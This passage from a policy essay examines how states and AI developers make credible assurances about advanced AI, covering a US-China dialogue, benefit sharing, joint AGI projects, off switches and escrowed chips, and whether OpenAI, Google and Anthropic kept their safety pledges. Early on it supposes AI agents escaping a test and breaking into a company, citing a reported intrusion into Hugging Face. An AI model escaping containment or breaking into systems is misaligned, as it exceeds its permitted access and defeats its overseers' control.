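In November Bessent described the aims more fully. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command. He said the channel was meant to let each country promptly warn the other of serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that he wanted no illusions about the two countries' differences, and that they would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were about to meet for the third time that year.

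None of these aims is a security guarantee. Neither government has offered through the dialogue to limit its lead or to leave the other's nuclear forces or data centres alone. The channel could still prevent a war that nobody wanted. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington could tell Beijing within minutes that it was an accident. But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. Beijing would have more reason to believe the message if Washington also sent the agents' logs and offered to help shut them down, and if earlier warnings through the channel had proved true.

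## Giving others a share of the benefits or a hold on the developer

A leader in AI, meaning a state together with the AI companies on its territory, can make its promises easier to believe by giving other countries a share in its AI or some hold on the leader. A share lets them profit when the leader's AI succeeds. For example, a Chinese investment fund that owned part of OpenAI would have a share in American AI. Countries have a hold if they can withdraw or destroy something the leader values when it breaks its word. A country that housed American AI chips and could seize them would have a hold on the United States.

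A share of the benefits mainly addresses the fear of exclusion, that other countries will grow rich from AI and leave one's own behind. It does much less to address the fear of domination, because a leader able to dominate the recipients could also stop paying them. A hold on the leader could restrain it, but only if the hold still worked after the leader had become dominant.

### What a share is worth to a frightened rival

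In the threshold model described earlier, a rival would lose c in a preventive war and V if the leader dominated it, so it waits only while the chance of domination is at most c/V. Suppose the rival also receives benefits worth b for as long as the leader stays restrained, and loses them if there is a war or the leader dominates it. The highest risk it will tolerate becomes

(c + b) ÷ (V + b)

If c is 20 and V is 100, the rival tolerates a risk of 20% without a share. Benefits worth 10 raise this to 27%, and benefits worth 50 to 47%. But a rival that put the chance of domination at 60% would hold off only if the benefits were worth at least 100, as much as it would lose by being dominated. Sharing can therefore reassure a moderately worried rival, but hardly one that expects to be dominated.

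Benefits count towards b only if the rival could not get them without the leader's help. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn that deliberate sharing may be redundant if AI's benefits spread quickly through ordinary trade. China has strong AI companies of its own, so an offer of American AI would be worth less to Beijing than to a country with none.

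### Sharing technology, access or money

A leader can share the resources for building AI (such as chips and data), access to finished AI systems, or some of the money they earn. Dennis and colleagues think any of these might discourage a laggard from racing recklessly, because losing the race would be less bad for it. But in some models of AI competition, sharing technology could have the opposite effect, because a laggard that has given up the race as hopeless may rejoin if the technology narrows the gap.

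Money narrows the gap less directly, though a government can spend it on chips. It also requires the leader to keep paying. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a sizeable fraction of the world's economic output. This promise is easy to make while such profits are hypothetical, but a company has most reason to regret it once they are real, so a legally binding version would be much more credible. Governments have not been very generous with foreign aid. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income.

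Dennis and colleagues consider whether an extremely dominant United States might offer even its competitors restricted, conditional benefits, to reassure them that it would respect their basic economic and security interests. They expect this to be politically harder than sharing benefits with friendly countries. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests, also speculatively, that an international body could make competition between states less dangerous by giving them legitimate access to powerful AI.

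A serious drawback of access is that a country may come to depend on it. If the leader withdraws the benefits after the country has planned around them, the country may be more vulnerable than if it had never received them. The leader also gains a hold on the country, because it can threaten to withdraw access unless the country does what the leader wants.

### The fear of being cut off

Governments experienced some of this dependence in 2026, through the limits on access to Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra and the June order to Anthropic. How well they fared depended a good deal on what they could offer.

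The European Commission asked for Mythos but did not get it, while Britain's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release. A developer has a reason to keep inviting a government that does useful testing. This kind of access lets a government find out what a model can do, but doesn't guarantee that the government's hospitals can use the model.

China had no official access that could be withdrawn. Its own proposed ban on exporting AI that can attack critical infrastructure may be a sensible precaution, but it would also expose countries that rely on Chinese models to being cut off.

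A country without access to Mythos cannot use it to find and patch the flaws that others might exploit, so the fear of exclusion overlaps with the fear of attack. The leader could reduce this danger without sharing the model by telling software makers everywhere, including in China, about the flaws it finds. The Americans could no longer easily exploit the flaws they reported, though Beijing would still wonder whether they had kept the most useful ones to themselves.

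European customers had worried about American cloud services before they worried about AI models. On 30 April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced several pledges to them:

- A board made up entirely of European nationals would oversee Microsoft's European data centres under European law.
- Microsoft would go to court to contest any government's order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and would write this commitment into its contracts with European governments and the Commission.
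- It would keep a backup of its code in Switzerland, and European partners would have a legal right to use the code if they needed it to keep services running.

Two weeks later, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the United States had placed under sanctions, had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. But in June the legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's approval. He was speaking about privacy, not cut-offs, but both risks arise because the parent company has to obey American law, whatever the nationality of its European board.

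The promise to sue has some value, since American courts sometimes block government orders. But a lawsuit can take months, and a hospital needs its software every day. Even Anthropic, which was willing to fight the US government in court over another matter, obeyed the June order. A European government could try to sue Microsoft for breaking its contract, but Microsoft would argue that American law left it no choice.

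The pledge to keep a backup of Microsoft's code in Switzerland is the most convincing of these, because it gives Europeans something to use if Microsoft stops cooperating. Many of the servers they would need are already in Europe. They would still have to find engineers who understood the code, and they would gradually fall behind without Microsoft's updates. A backup of cloud software also would not include the weights of OpenAI's models. An AI developer making a similar pledge would have to deposit its weights abroad, where someone might steal them and remove the safeguards.

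### Foreign owners of AI companies

Unlike customers, who can lose access, shareholders own part of the company. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence and that people and governments everywhere, including rivals of the United States, be free to buy shares. A single country and its citizens might own up to about 20% of a company. The company's home government would regulate it but promise not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

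Bostrom argues that this proposal would be fairer than it looks. If the United States built AGI as a national project, about 96% of the world's people would own none of it. Share ownership is also very unequal, but he estimates that ownership of an American project would be slightly more unequal worldwide, even if all Americans owned it equally. He also considers the proposal close to how things already work, and says he is not very strongly convinced of it.

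Shareholders might have little control. Bostrom describes how a company could issue some shares with one vote and others with 10 or 1,000. Suppose a company has 99 ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founders own one special share with 1,000 votes. A country that bought 20 ordinary shares would receive 20% of the profits but only 1.8% of the votes. Under his proposal, the company might sell shares with extra votes only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI.

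Bostrom suggests several ways to discourage the United States from seizing the company: putting the promises into laws and treaties, holding some intellectual property through foreign companies, and spreading data centres across several countries. He also expects rich and influential Americans who owned shares to oppose a seizure, since it would threaten their property too. Multinational companies do something similar when they bring in local business families as part-owners of a mine or power station in an unstable country.

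These protections work best against ordinary greed and less well in a conflict between great powers, when governments readily override foreigners' property rights. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. They had good reason, but any government considering a large stake in American AI will have noticed that foreign holdings can be frozen.

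The freeze also shows that a share can give others leverage over its owner. If China owned 20% of the leading American AI company, the United States could threaten to confiscate the stake. That might help keep the peace, because China would have more to lose by attacking. But the stake would do more to reassure the United States about China's conduct than to reassure China about American conduct.

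Bostrom concedes that the United States might still restrict sales of its best AI to other countries, and that rivals would therefore keep their own projects even if they trusted the promises about property. He hopes the prospect of profits would make those projects a little smaller or less urgent. He thinks rivals might even step back from the race if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous for everyone. In that case, they would step back mostly because of the danger, and the shares would mainly make it easier to accept second place.

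### A project that several states own

Governments could also own the developer jointly. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, bases this idea on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global communications satellite network. The United States could have built the network alone but chose to share it, partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War. Members paid for the satellites and received a return on their investment, use of the system and free access to its technical information.

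MacAskill drafted a detailed version of the idea in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and a few countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

| | Intelsat from 1964 | The proposed AGI project |
|---|---|---|
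| American votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | 52% |
| Major decisions | The United States plus members with 12.5% of the votes, or 8.5% for some decisions after a 60-day deadlock | Two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members |
| Who manages or builds the technology | An American company manages the system and hires contractors | One or more AI companies under contract |
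| Protection against an American takeover | A commitment to negotiate a new agreement later | Off switches for the founding members, and model weights divided among them |
| The main rival | The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own system in 1971 | China may join, but not as a founding member |

Intelsat is an encouraging example because the United States gave up control of it as promised. Under the agreement that took effect in 1973, the American vote could not exceed 40%, and the American company lost its role as manager. The United States had agreed to this partly because it expected its technological lead to shrink anyway and needed other countries to provide radio frequencies and ground stations. A country whose lead in AI was growing would have less reason to promise to give up control later, or to keep that promise.

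The AGI project therefore has stronger protections. Half of its data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding member would have access to the off switches. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founding members agreed. With nine founding members, the United States would need five others to agree. These arrangements would make it much harder for a president to seize a finished model. But a model has to be decrypted to run, and whoever operates the computers may then be able to copy it. Forethought leaves open whether members could enforce their agreement against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

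This project would give American allies real influence, but China much less. All the founding members are friendly to the United States, so China would have to rely on countries such as Canada and Germany to switch off an American project that threatened it. Countries that stopped training the most advanced models would receive cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a promise that it would not be used against their sovereignty, and part of a 10% stake in the project. The project would distribute half of this stake equally among countries and half by population. If nearly every country qualified, China would receive a little under 1% of the project, though it could buy more.

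In exchange, China would have to give up its own attempt to keep pace, as Ukraine gave up its warheads for a promise. The project would also be more frightening than a purely American one in one respect, because members would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to get decisively ahead. Forethought wants this lead so that the project can slow down when AI becomes dangerous, but Beijing would have to trust the members to use it that way.

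Intelsat was also easier to share than an AGI would be. Armed forces built their own classified satellites, so countries could share a civilian network without sharing the military one. The hardest problem with AI is that an AGI could do both civilian and military work, which makes governments less willing to share it and makes exclusion from it more threatening.

### Deposits that a leader would forfeit

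Another country is better protected against domination if it can penalize the leader for attempting it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States put money or other valuable assets in escrow, where an independent third party would hold them and return them only if the United States showed restraint. This is the reducible cost described earlier.

Hostile states have used escrow successfully. In January 1981 Iran agreed to free 52 American hostages, partly in return for the release of assets the United States had frozen. The United States moved nearly $8 billion into an account that Algeria's central bank held at the Bank of England, to be released only after Algeria confirmed that the hostages had left Iran. Neither side had to trust the other for more than a few hours, and everyone could see whether the hostages had left. A promise never to dominate anyone is different because no single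 event would show that it had been fulfilled.

The date for returning the leader's deposit is therefore hard to set. If the agreement returned the money after ten years, an aggressive leader could wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest suggest setting the date well after the leader's AI reaches a certain level. This would give rivals some time to catch up or negotiate, but they would have to agree on how to measure that level, and the protection would still end.

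Their more promising idea is for the leader to leave something in others' possession while continuing to use it. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. It would never need to take them back, and if it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them.

The deposit must also be large enough. In the earlier game, domination was worth 50 to an aggressive leader, so the leader had to expect to lose at least that much. Because of the power-shift problem, a fixed sum that is large enough today might be too small later. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI could not make more abundant, such as treasured historical artefacts. With regular increases, a missed payment would also be a warning. The artefacts seem less useful, since a government willing to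 conquer China would probably accept losing them.

Chips keep their importance better than money, but the leader can become less dependent on the chips it keeps abroad by building more at home. Suppose the United States had 100 chips and kept 30 of them abroad. If it then built 200 more at home, only 10% of its chips would be abroad, and it could do without them. The agreement would have to fix the proportion of chips abroad, so inspectors would need to count the chips in the United States, including any in undeclared data centres.

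The third difficulty is that a dominant leader might take its deposit back. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on another country, so the leader would have to attack both countries at once. This is an obstacle, but a smaller one for a leader whose AI can attack many computer networks in the same minute. To destroy the chips, the host would need a method that the leader could not disable remotely and officials willing to use it immediately.

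Finding such a host would be difficult. In May 2025, American and Emirati companies announced an AI data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The United Arab Emirates could seize chips there, but it buys American weapons and hosts American forces, so it would probably not seize them to protect China. China would be willing to seize American chips on its own territory, but it might do so before the United States broke any promise. It might also steal the models running on them.

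Bostrom describes a way to spread this power across several countries. Each would have a secret key and use it to send regular messages to American data centres, which would stop working if too few messages arrived. If nine countries had keys and the data centres needed four messages, any six countries could stop them but no five could. No single country could blackmail the United States, or prevent the others from acting by being too timid to join them. But an American government could more easily tamper with data centres on American soil. Aarne and Petrie raise the opposite concern about chips that need a licence to operate. They suggest that a deliberate flaw in the licensing system might let one bloc restrict another's chips in ways nobody had agreed to.

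Some countries already have a hold on the United States without any agreement. American AI depends on chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. Forethought points out that this gives American allies more bargaining power than they had over satellites. They could lose that power if the United States learned to make the chips and machines itself, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI.

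### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to stop making them and dispose of those it had once a system of international control was working. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator.

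The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the risk of going first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors long before the United States gave up its last bomb. In July President Truman told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm against it. Moscow proposed the opposite order, with countries first banning atomic weapons and destroying their stocks within three months.

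The offer of shared ownership did little to reassure the Soviet Union. Most members of the United Nations then sided with the United States, so Moscow could expect to lose votes in the new authority, and it would have had no veto over punishment. American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb, and the United States could have rebuilt its arsenal faster than any other country could have built its first. The United States made the offer less reassuring still by testing two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July and passing a law in August that stopped it sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, its wartime partner.

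A better offer than the Baruch Plan might also have failed, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build his own bomb, and inspections of the Soviet Union would have exposed much more than uranium mines. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence that shared ownership cannot reassure a rival. It is better evidence that the order of steps matters. The Soviet Union would have become more exposed at once, but would have had nothing to withdraw or destroy if the Americans stopped before their last step. If the United States had placed some of its bombs or uranium under joint guard from the beginning, Moscow would at least have had something in exchange for accepting the first inspections.

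### Reagan's offer at Reykjavik

Forty years later, the United States was researching a system for shooting down nuclear missiles under President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Soviet leaders feared that such a system would make an American first strike safer. When Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik in October 1986, he proposed a treaty that would oblige the United States to share the system if it worked. He also offered to let Soviet representatives attend the tests.

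According to the transcripts, Gorbachev replied that he could not take the idea seriously. The United States would not sell his country oil equipment, machine tools or even dairy equipment, he said, so sharing SDI would be "a second American revolution". Reagan answered that he would have rejected the programme if he had thought it could not be shared.

Reagan may well have meant his promise to share SDI, but he would not have been in office to keep it. The system was at least a decade away, and he had to leave office in January 1989. At one point he imagined himself and Gorbachev returning to Iceland in ten years with the last missile from each country, by which time he would be so old that Gorbachev would not recognise him. The story reminded Gorbachev that another president would decide whether to share SDI. By then the United States might have had a working shield and little to fear from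 refusing. Sharing the design would also have shown Soviet engineers how to defeat it, which would have given that president a defensible reason to break the promise.

Gorbachev's remark about dairies suggests that the United States might have made its offer a little more believable by first relaxing its controls on harmless technology. That would have required an immediate concession and shown whether Congress and the Pentagon would go along. Refusing to share milking machines made the promise to share a missile shield hard to take seriously, although sharing them would not have proved that a later government would keep that promise.

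Gorbachev asked instead that the Americans confine their work on SDI to the laboratory for ten years, a limit he could see them keeping. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without an agreement, although the two men had come close to agreeing to abolish much or all of their nuclear arsenals. Fourteen months later they signed a treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. It did not require either side to share anything, and each sent inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles.

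## What AI companies have promised and whether they kept it

Most assurances from AI companies are promises about how they will run their business, because companies don't have missiles they can destroy in front of inspectors, as some states do. In this section, "developer" means a company, and its promises are mainly addressed to the public and competing companies. As with states, a promise is more credible if the company would lose something by breaking it. Often it would lose only its reputation, but some promises are backed by a board, a court or a condition about competitors.

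| What stands behind the promise | Example | Who could make a breach costly | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI weapons | Employees, customers and the press | Google withdrew it in 2025 |
| Reputation | OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power | The same people, if they find out | Insiders say the safety team got far less, while OpenAI says it is keeping the pledge |
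| A governance structure | A nonprofit board's control of OpenAI | The board | In 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, who was back within days |
| A contract | OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California | The state's attorney general, in court | OpenAI must keep publishing its Charter |
| A condition about others | Anthropic's pledge to pause, as revised in 2026 | Hardly anyone, unless the condition is met | Anthropic need not pause if it lacks a significant lead |

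### Google's pledge on weapons

Thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018, after the protests, chief executive Sundar Pichai listed uses of AI that Google would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics, these included weapons, anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others to do so, and surveillance that violated international norms.

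Google dropped both promises on 4 February 2025. In their place it promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained that the technology had evolved rapidly since 2018. They also described a "global competition" for leadership in AI (Fortune, 2025). They said that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together (AFP in Fortune, 2025).

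Google openly announced that it was dropping its promise about weapons, which is better than breaking it in secret. But it gave no advance notice, and nobody outside the company had any right to object. Google's reason was competition between countries. That should worry a foreign government that had relied on the promise, because a promise that can be dropped for that reason is least reliable when competition is most intense.

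The wording had never given such a government much assurance. A model like Mythos, which finds software flaws for both defenders and attackers, does not have injury as its "principal purpose", so Google could probably have sold one to the Pentagon without breaking its promise.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. "Compute" means computing power, which AI researchers need for experiments. OpenAI called the team its main bet but said it expected many other teams to contribute.

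Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team, after both of its leaders had resigned. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never got close to 20%. Managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. One of these people said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the figure, so the team did not know whether to expect equal yearly shares or most of the compute in the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

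Four people who worked on the team or closely with it put its share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute, according to a later New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI reserved its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, complained to the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, who reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic.

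In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI about its safety practices. The company replied that it would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety research over several years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post reproduced by NDTV. The original announcement partly supports him, since it never reserved all the compute for one team. But it reserved the compute for controlling superintelligence, whereas "safety efforts" could include keeping ChatGPT from giving dangerous medical advice.

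The pledge is even harder to check because it covered four years and was based on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units. OpenAI had then promised the team 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If the company's total use grew to 400 units a year, those 5 units would be 1.25% of it. The team could therefore receive about 1% of the company's compute in a given year while OpenAI truthfully said it was on course to keep a promise of "20%". OpenAI could also wait until shortly before July 2027 to provide most of the compute. Kahn's sources say the team received far less than even 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but the company has not published figures that would confirm or refute this.

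Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign agreements not to criticise OpenAI, or risk losing shares they had already earned. This gave the people best placed to expose a broken promise a financial reason to keep quiet. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never taken anyone's shares back. In its reply to the senators, OpenAI promised not to enforce the agreements.

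OpenAI had already benefited from the pledge by then. Leike told the New Yorker that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool", because researchers who worried about safety had a reason to stay. A company can benefit from such a promise the day it announces it, then spend the money over several years or not at all. If OpenAI had bought the compute in advance and given an outside body control of it, it would have spent the money before it benefited.

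### How sixteen companies scored on their White House commitments

A few famous cases may give a misleading picture, because broken promises attract more attention than kept ones. In 2025 Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani published a broader study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* It covers eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from seven companies in July 2023, and later from nine more. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangers before release, protect model weights from theft, label AI-generated content and report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

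The researchers broke each commitment into specific criteria and gave companies points for what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, and their conduct may be better or worse. A company with strong security that published nothing about it would score zero, though it might have good reason not to describe its defences to attackers. A company might also publish an impressive policy and ignore it. OpenAI's first place is therefore compatible with the complaints about its compute. The commitments were also vague, so the researchers had to decide what would count as keeping them. Several applied only to models more powerful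 than any on the market in 2023, so a company that built no such model could score badly without breaking a commitment.

The scores of zero for weight security still matter to anyone who has to rely on these promises. China's security minister fears that someone will use a model like Mythos against his country, which could happen if criminals stole it. If a company discloses nothing about its security, he has no more reason to trust that its models are secure than he had before it made its promise. The researchers recommend that companies publish how they are meeting each commitment, in a form others can verify.

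### OpenAI's Charter and the board behind it

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race without time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

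The promise in OpenAI's Charter could be a powerful assurance, because a company that is behind has less reason to skimp on safety if it expects help from the leader, and a leader can slow its own work if it expects its competitor to stop competing. But OpenAI itself judges whether a competitor shares its values and how close that competitor is to building AGI. In June 2025 Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", meaning the rise of superintelligence. Farrow and Marantz suggest that, by the Charter's terms, this was arguably when OpenAI might stop competing. OpenAI continued to compete, and nobody could prove that it had broken its promise.

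OpenAI also made commercial agreements that could have stopped it from honoring this clause. According to the New Yorker investigation, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made preserving the clause his first demand when the company negotiated an investment from Microsoft, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone, and concluded that "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember this. Amodei left in 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues, so he is describing a competitor.

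*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new list of commitments that April without the clause. Euronews (2026) probably went too far in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside, since Altman did not say he was repealing the Charter, and it was still on OpenAI's website in June. The closest he came to restating the clause was to say he expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he made a poor start by leaving out the Charter's best-known promise without explaining whether it still applied.

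The Charter now has some legal support. To reorganise its business in October 2025, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) obliges OpenAI's new for-profit company to publish the Charter, and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, lists the promise to stop and assist among those that survived.

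A contract like this is an improvement on a blog post, but it is unclear what a court would enforce. The agreement refers to the Charter by its web address, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI may edit the page. Even if the wording could not change, a judge would have to decide whether a competitor was "value-aligned". The competitor probably could not sue, since only California and OpenAI are parties.

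The terms on governance are more precise. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit company. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit board. OpenAI must also give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's control or mission. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but no power to veto the change.

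One critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do. Employees threatened to leave, the company rehired him, and several of the directors who had voted against him left the board. This episode supports Weissman's conclusion better than the lack of evidence he cites, because it shows that a board can have full legal power over a company and still be unable to use it if the employees are ready to leave.

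The new arrangement does not remove that problem, and most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the for-profit board. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that it can cancel a release, but not whether the safety committee could cancel one that Altman and the staff wanted.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made its best-known promise in September 2023, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy. It said it would pause the training of more powerful models if its models became dangerous faster than it could put the necessary safeguards in place. Other developers later adopted similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that eight of twelve companies had set conditions for halting development and nine had set conditions for halting a release. All twelve had also provided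 for updating their policies.

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety policy, which no longer commits the company to pause whenever its safeguards are inadequate. The company would consider delaying dangerous work if it had a significant lead, but not if a competitor was close behind. Daily Sabah describes the new policy as having two columns, one for what Anthropic will do on its own and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do but won't commit to alone.

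Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models. The company also said that the science of testing models had not produced the clear danger thresholds it had hoped for, that governments had been slow to regulate, and that one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. For instance, protecting a model from the best state hackers would probably require a government's help.

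The argument about careless competitors is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in 2023, when Anthropic already knew it had competitors. An earlier version of the policy also let it relax its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without them. The difference by 2026 was that Anthropic had more to lose by keeping the promise. In May 2025, it had applied stricter protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Those protections were a burden, but a much smaller one than a pause would have been, because Anthropic could still release the model.

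This resembles the power-shift problem for states, because the temptation to continue rather than pause grew while the penalty for changing the policy remained a few days of bad press. A competitor who had counted on Anthropic to pause would have lost that protection just as Anthropic's models were becoming dangerous enough to trigger a pause.

Two months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic was still cautious enough to keep Mythos from the public, although its new policy left it more freedom than the old one. But when a company is more careful than its promises require, outsiders have to rely on its judgement, which a promise is supposed to make unnecessary.

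### When the customer is the Pentagon

In the same week that Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, it accepted heavy losses to keep another promise: that its models would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. The models were already running on the Pentagon's classified networks under terms that ruled out both uses. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful" uses and gave it until 27 February to agree.

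The Pentagon said it had no interest in unlawful surveillance and already had rules on autonomous weapons. It objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could do. An officer could not call a supplier in San Francisco during an operation to ask whether a use was acceptable. Unlike Anthropic's executives, elected officials and the courts answer to the public.

Amodei replied that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of nearly every American's life. He said today's models were too unreliable to fire weapons without a person in control, but he did not rule out such use forever. He also said Anthropic supported foreign intelligence work and did not want to approve individual operations.

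When the deadline passed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law. While the cases continued, Anthropic could work with civilian agencies but remained excluded from Pentagon contracts.

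OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After critics pointed out that these limits seemed to depend on existing law, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance, and Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". As Anthropic had argued, a limit that depends on existing law gives citizens no extra protection if the law is too weak.

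Both sides had a case. It is uncomfortable for a company to restrict an elected government, and for a government to try to ruin a supplier over contract terms it had once accepted. The dispute is unusually good evidence about promises, because a company that planned to give in would have done so before losing a contract worth up to $200 million and risking its other federal business. The publicity offset some of the loss by bringing Anthropic customers, and its Claude app soon led Apple's American chart of free apps.

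Americans have the most reason to be reassured by Anthropic's refusal, but it kept only Anthropic's own models out of the forbidden uses, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. The refusal gave foreigners almost no assurance, since the limit on surveillance covered only Americans and neither limit would have stopped an American officer from ordering a cyberattack on Chinese power grids. Chinese officials may have concluded that the US government will try to ruin a company that places limits on it, which makes any company's promise to a foreign country less believable.

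### Promises to slow down if others do

Since Anthropic changed its policy, most new promises of restraint by leading developers have depended on what other developers do. Daily Sabah reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed a global system for temporarily suspending the most advanced work, but only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead. OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development "if necessary". At the time, each company was releasing a new model every four to six weeks. In July, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government for help with pacing tools, which would let them slow down, but they did not yet promise to do so.

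In September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, Amodei published an essay calling for frontier AI development to be paced. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarises his plan. The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The leading developers, with help from democratic governments, would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then seek agreements with rivals such as China, starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be hardest.

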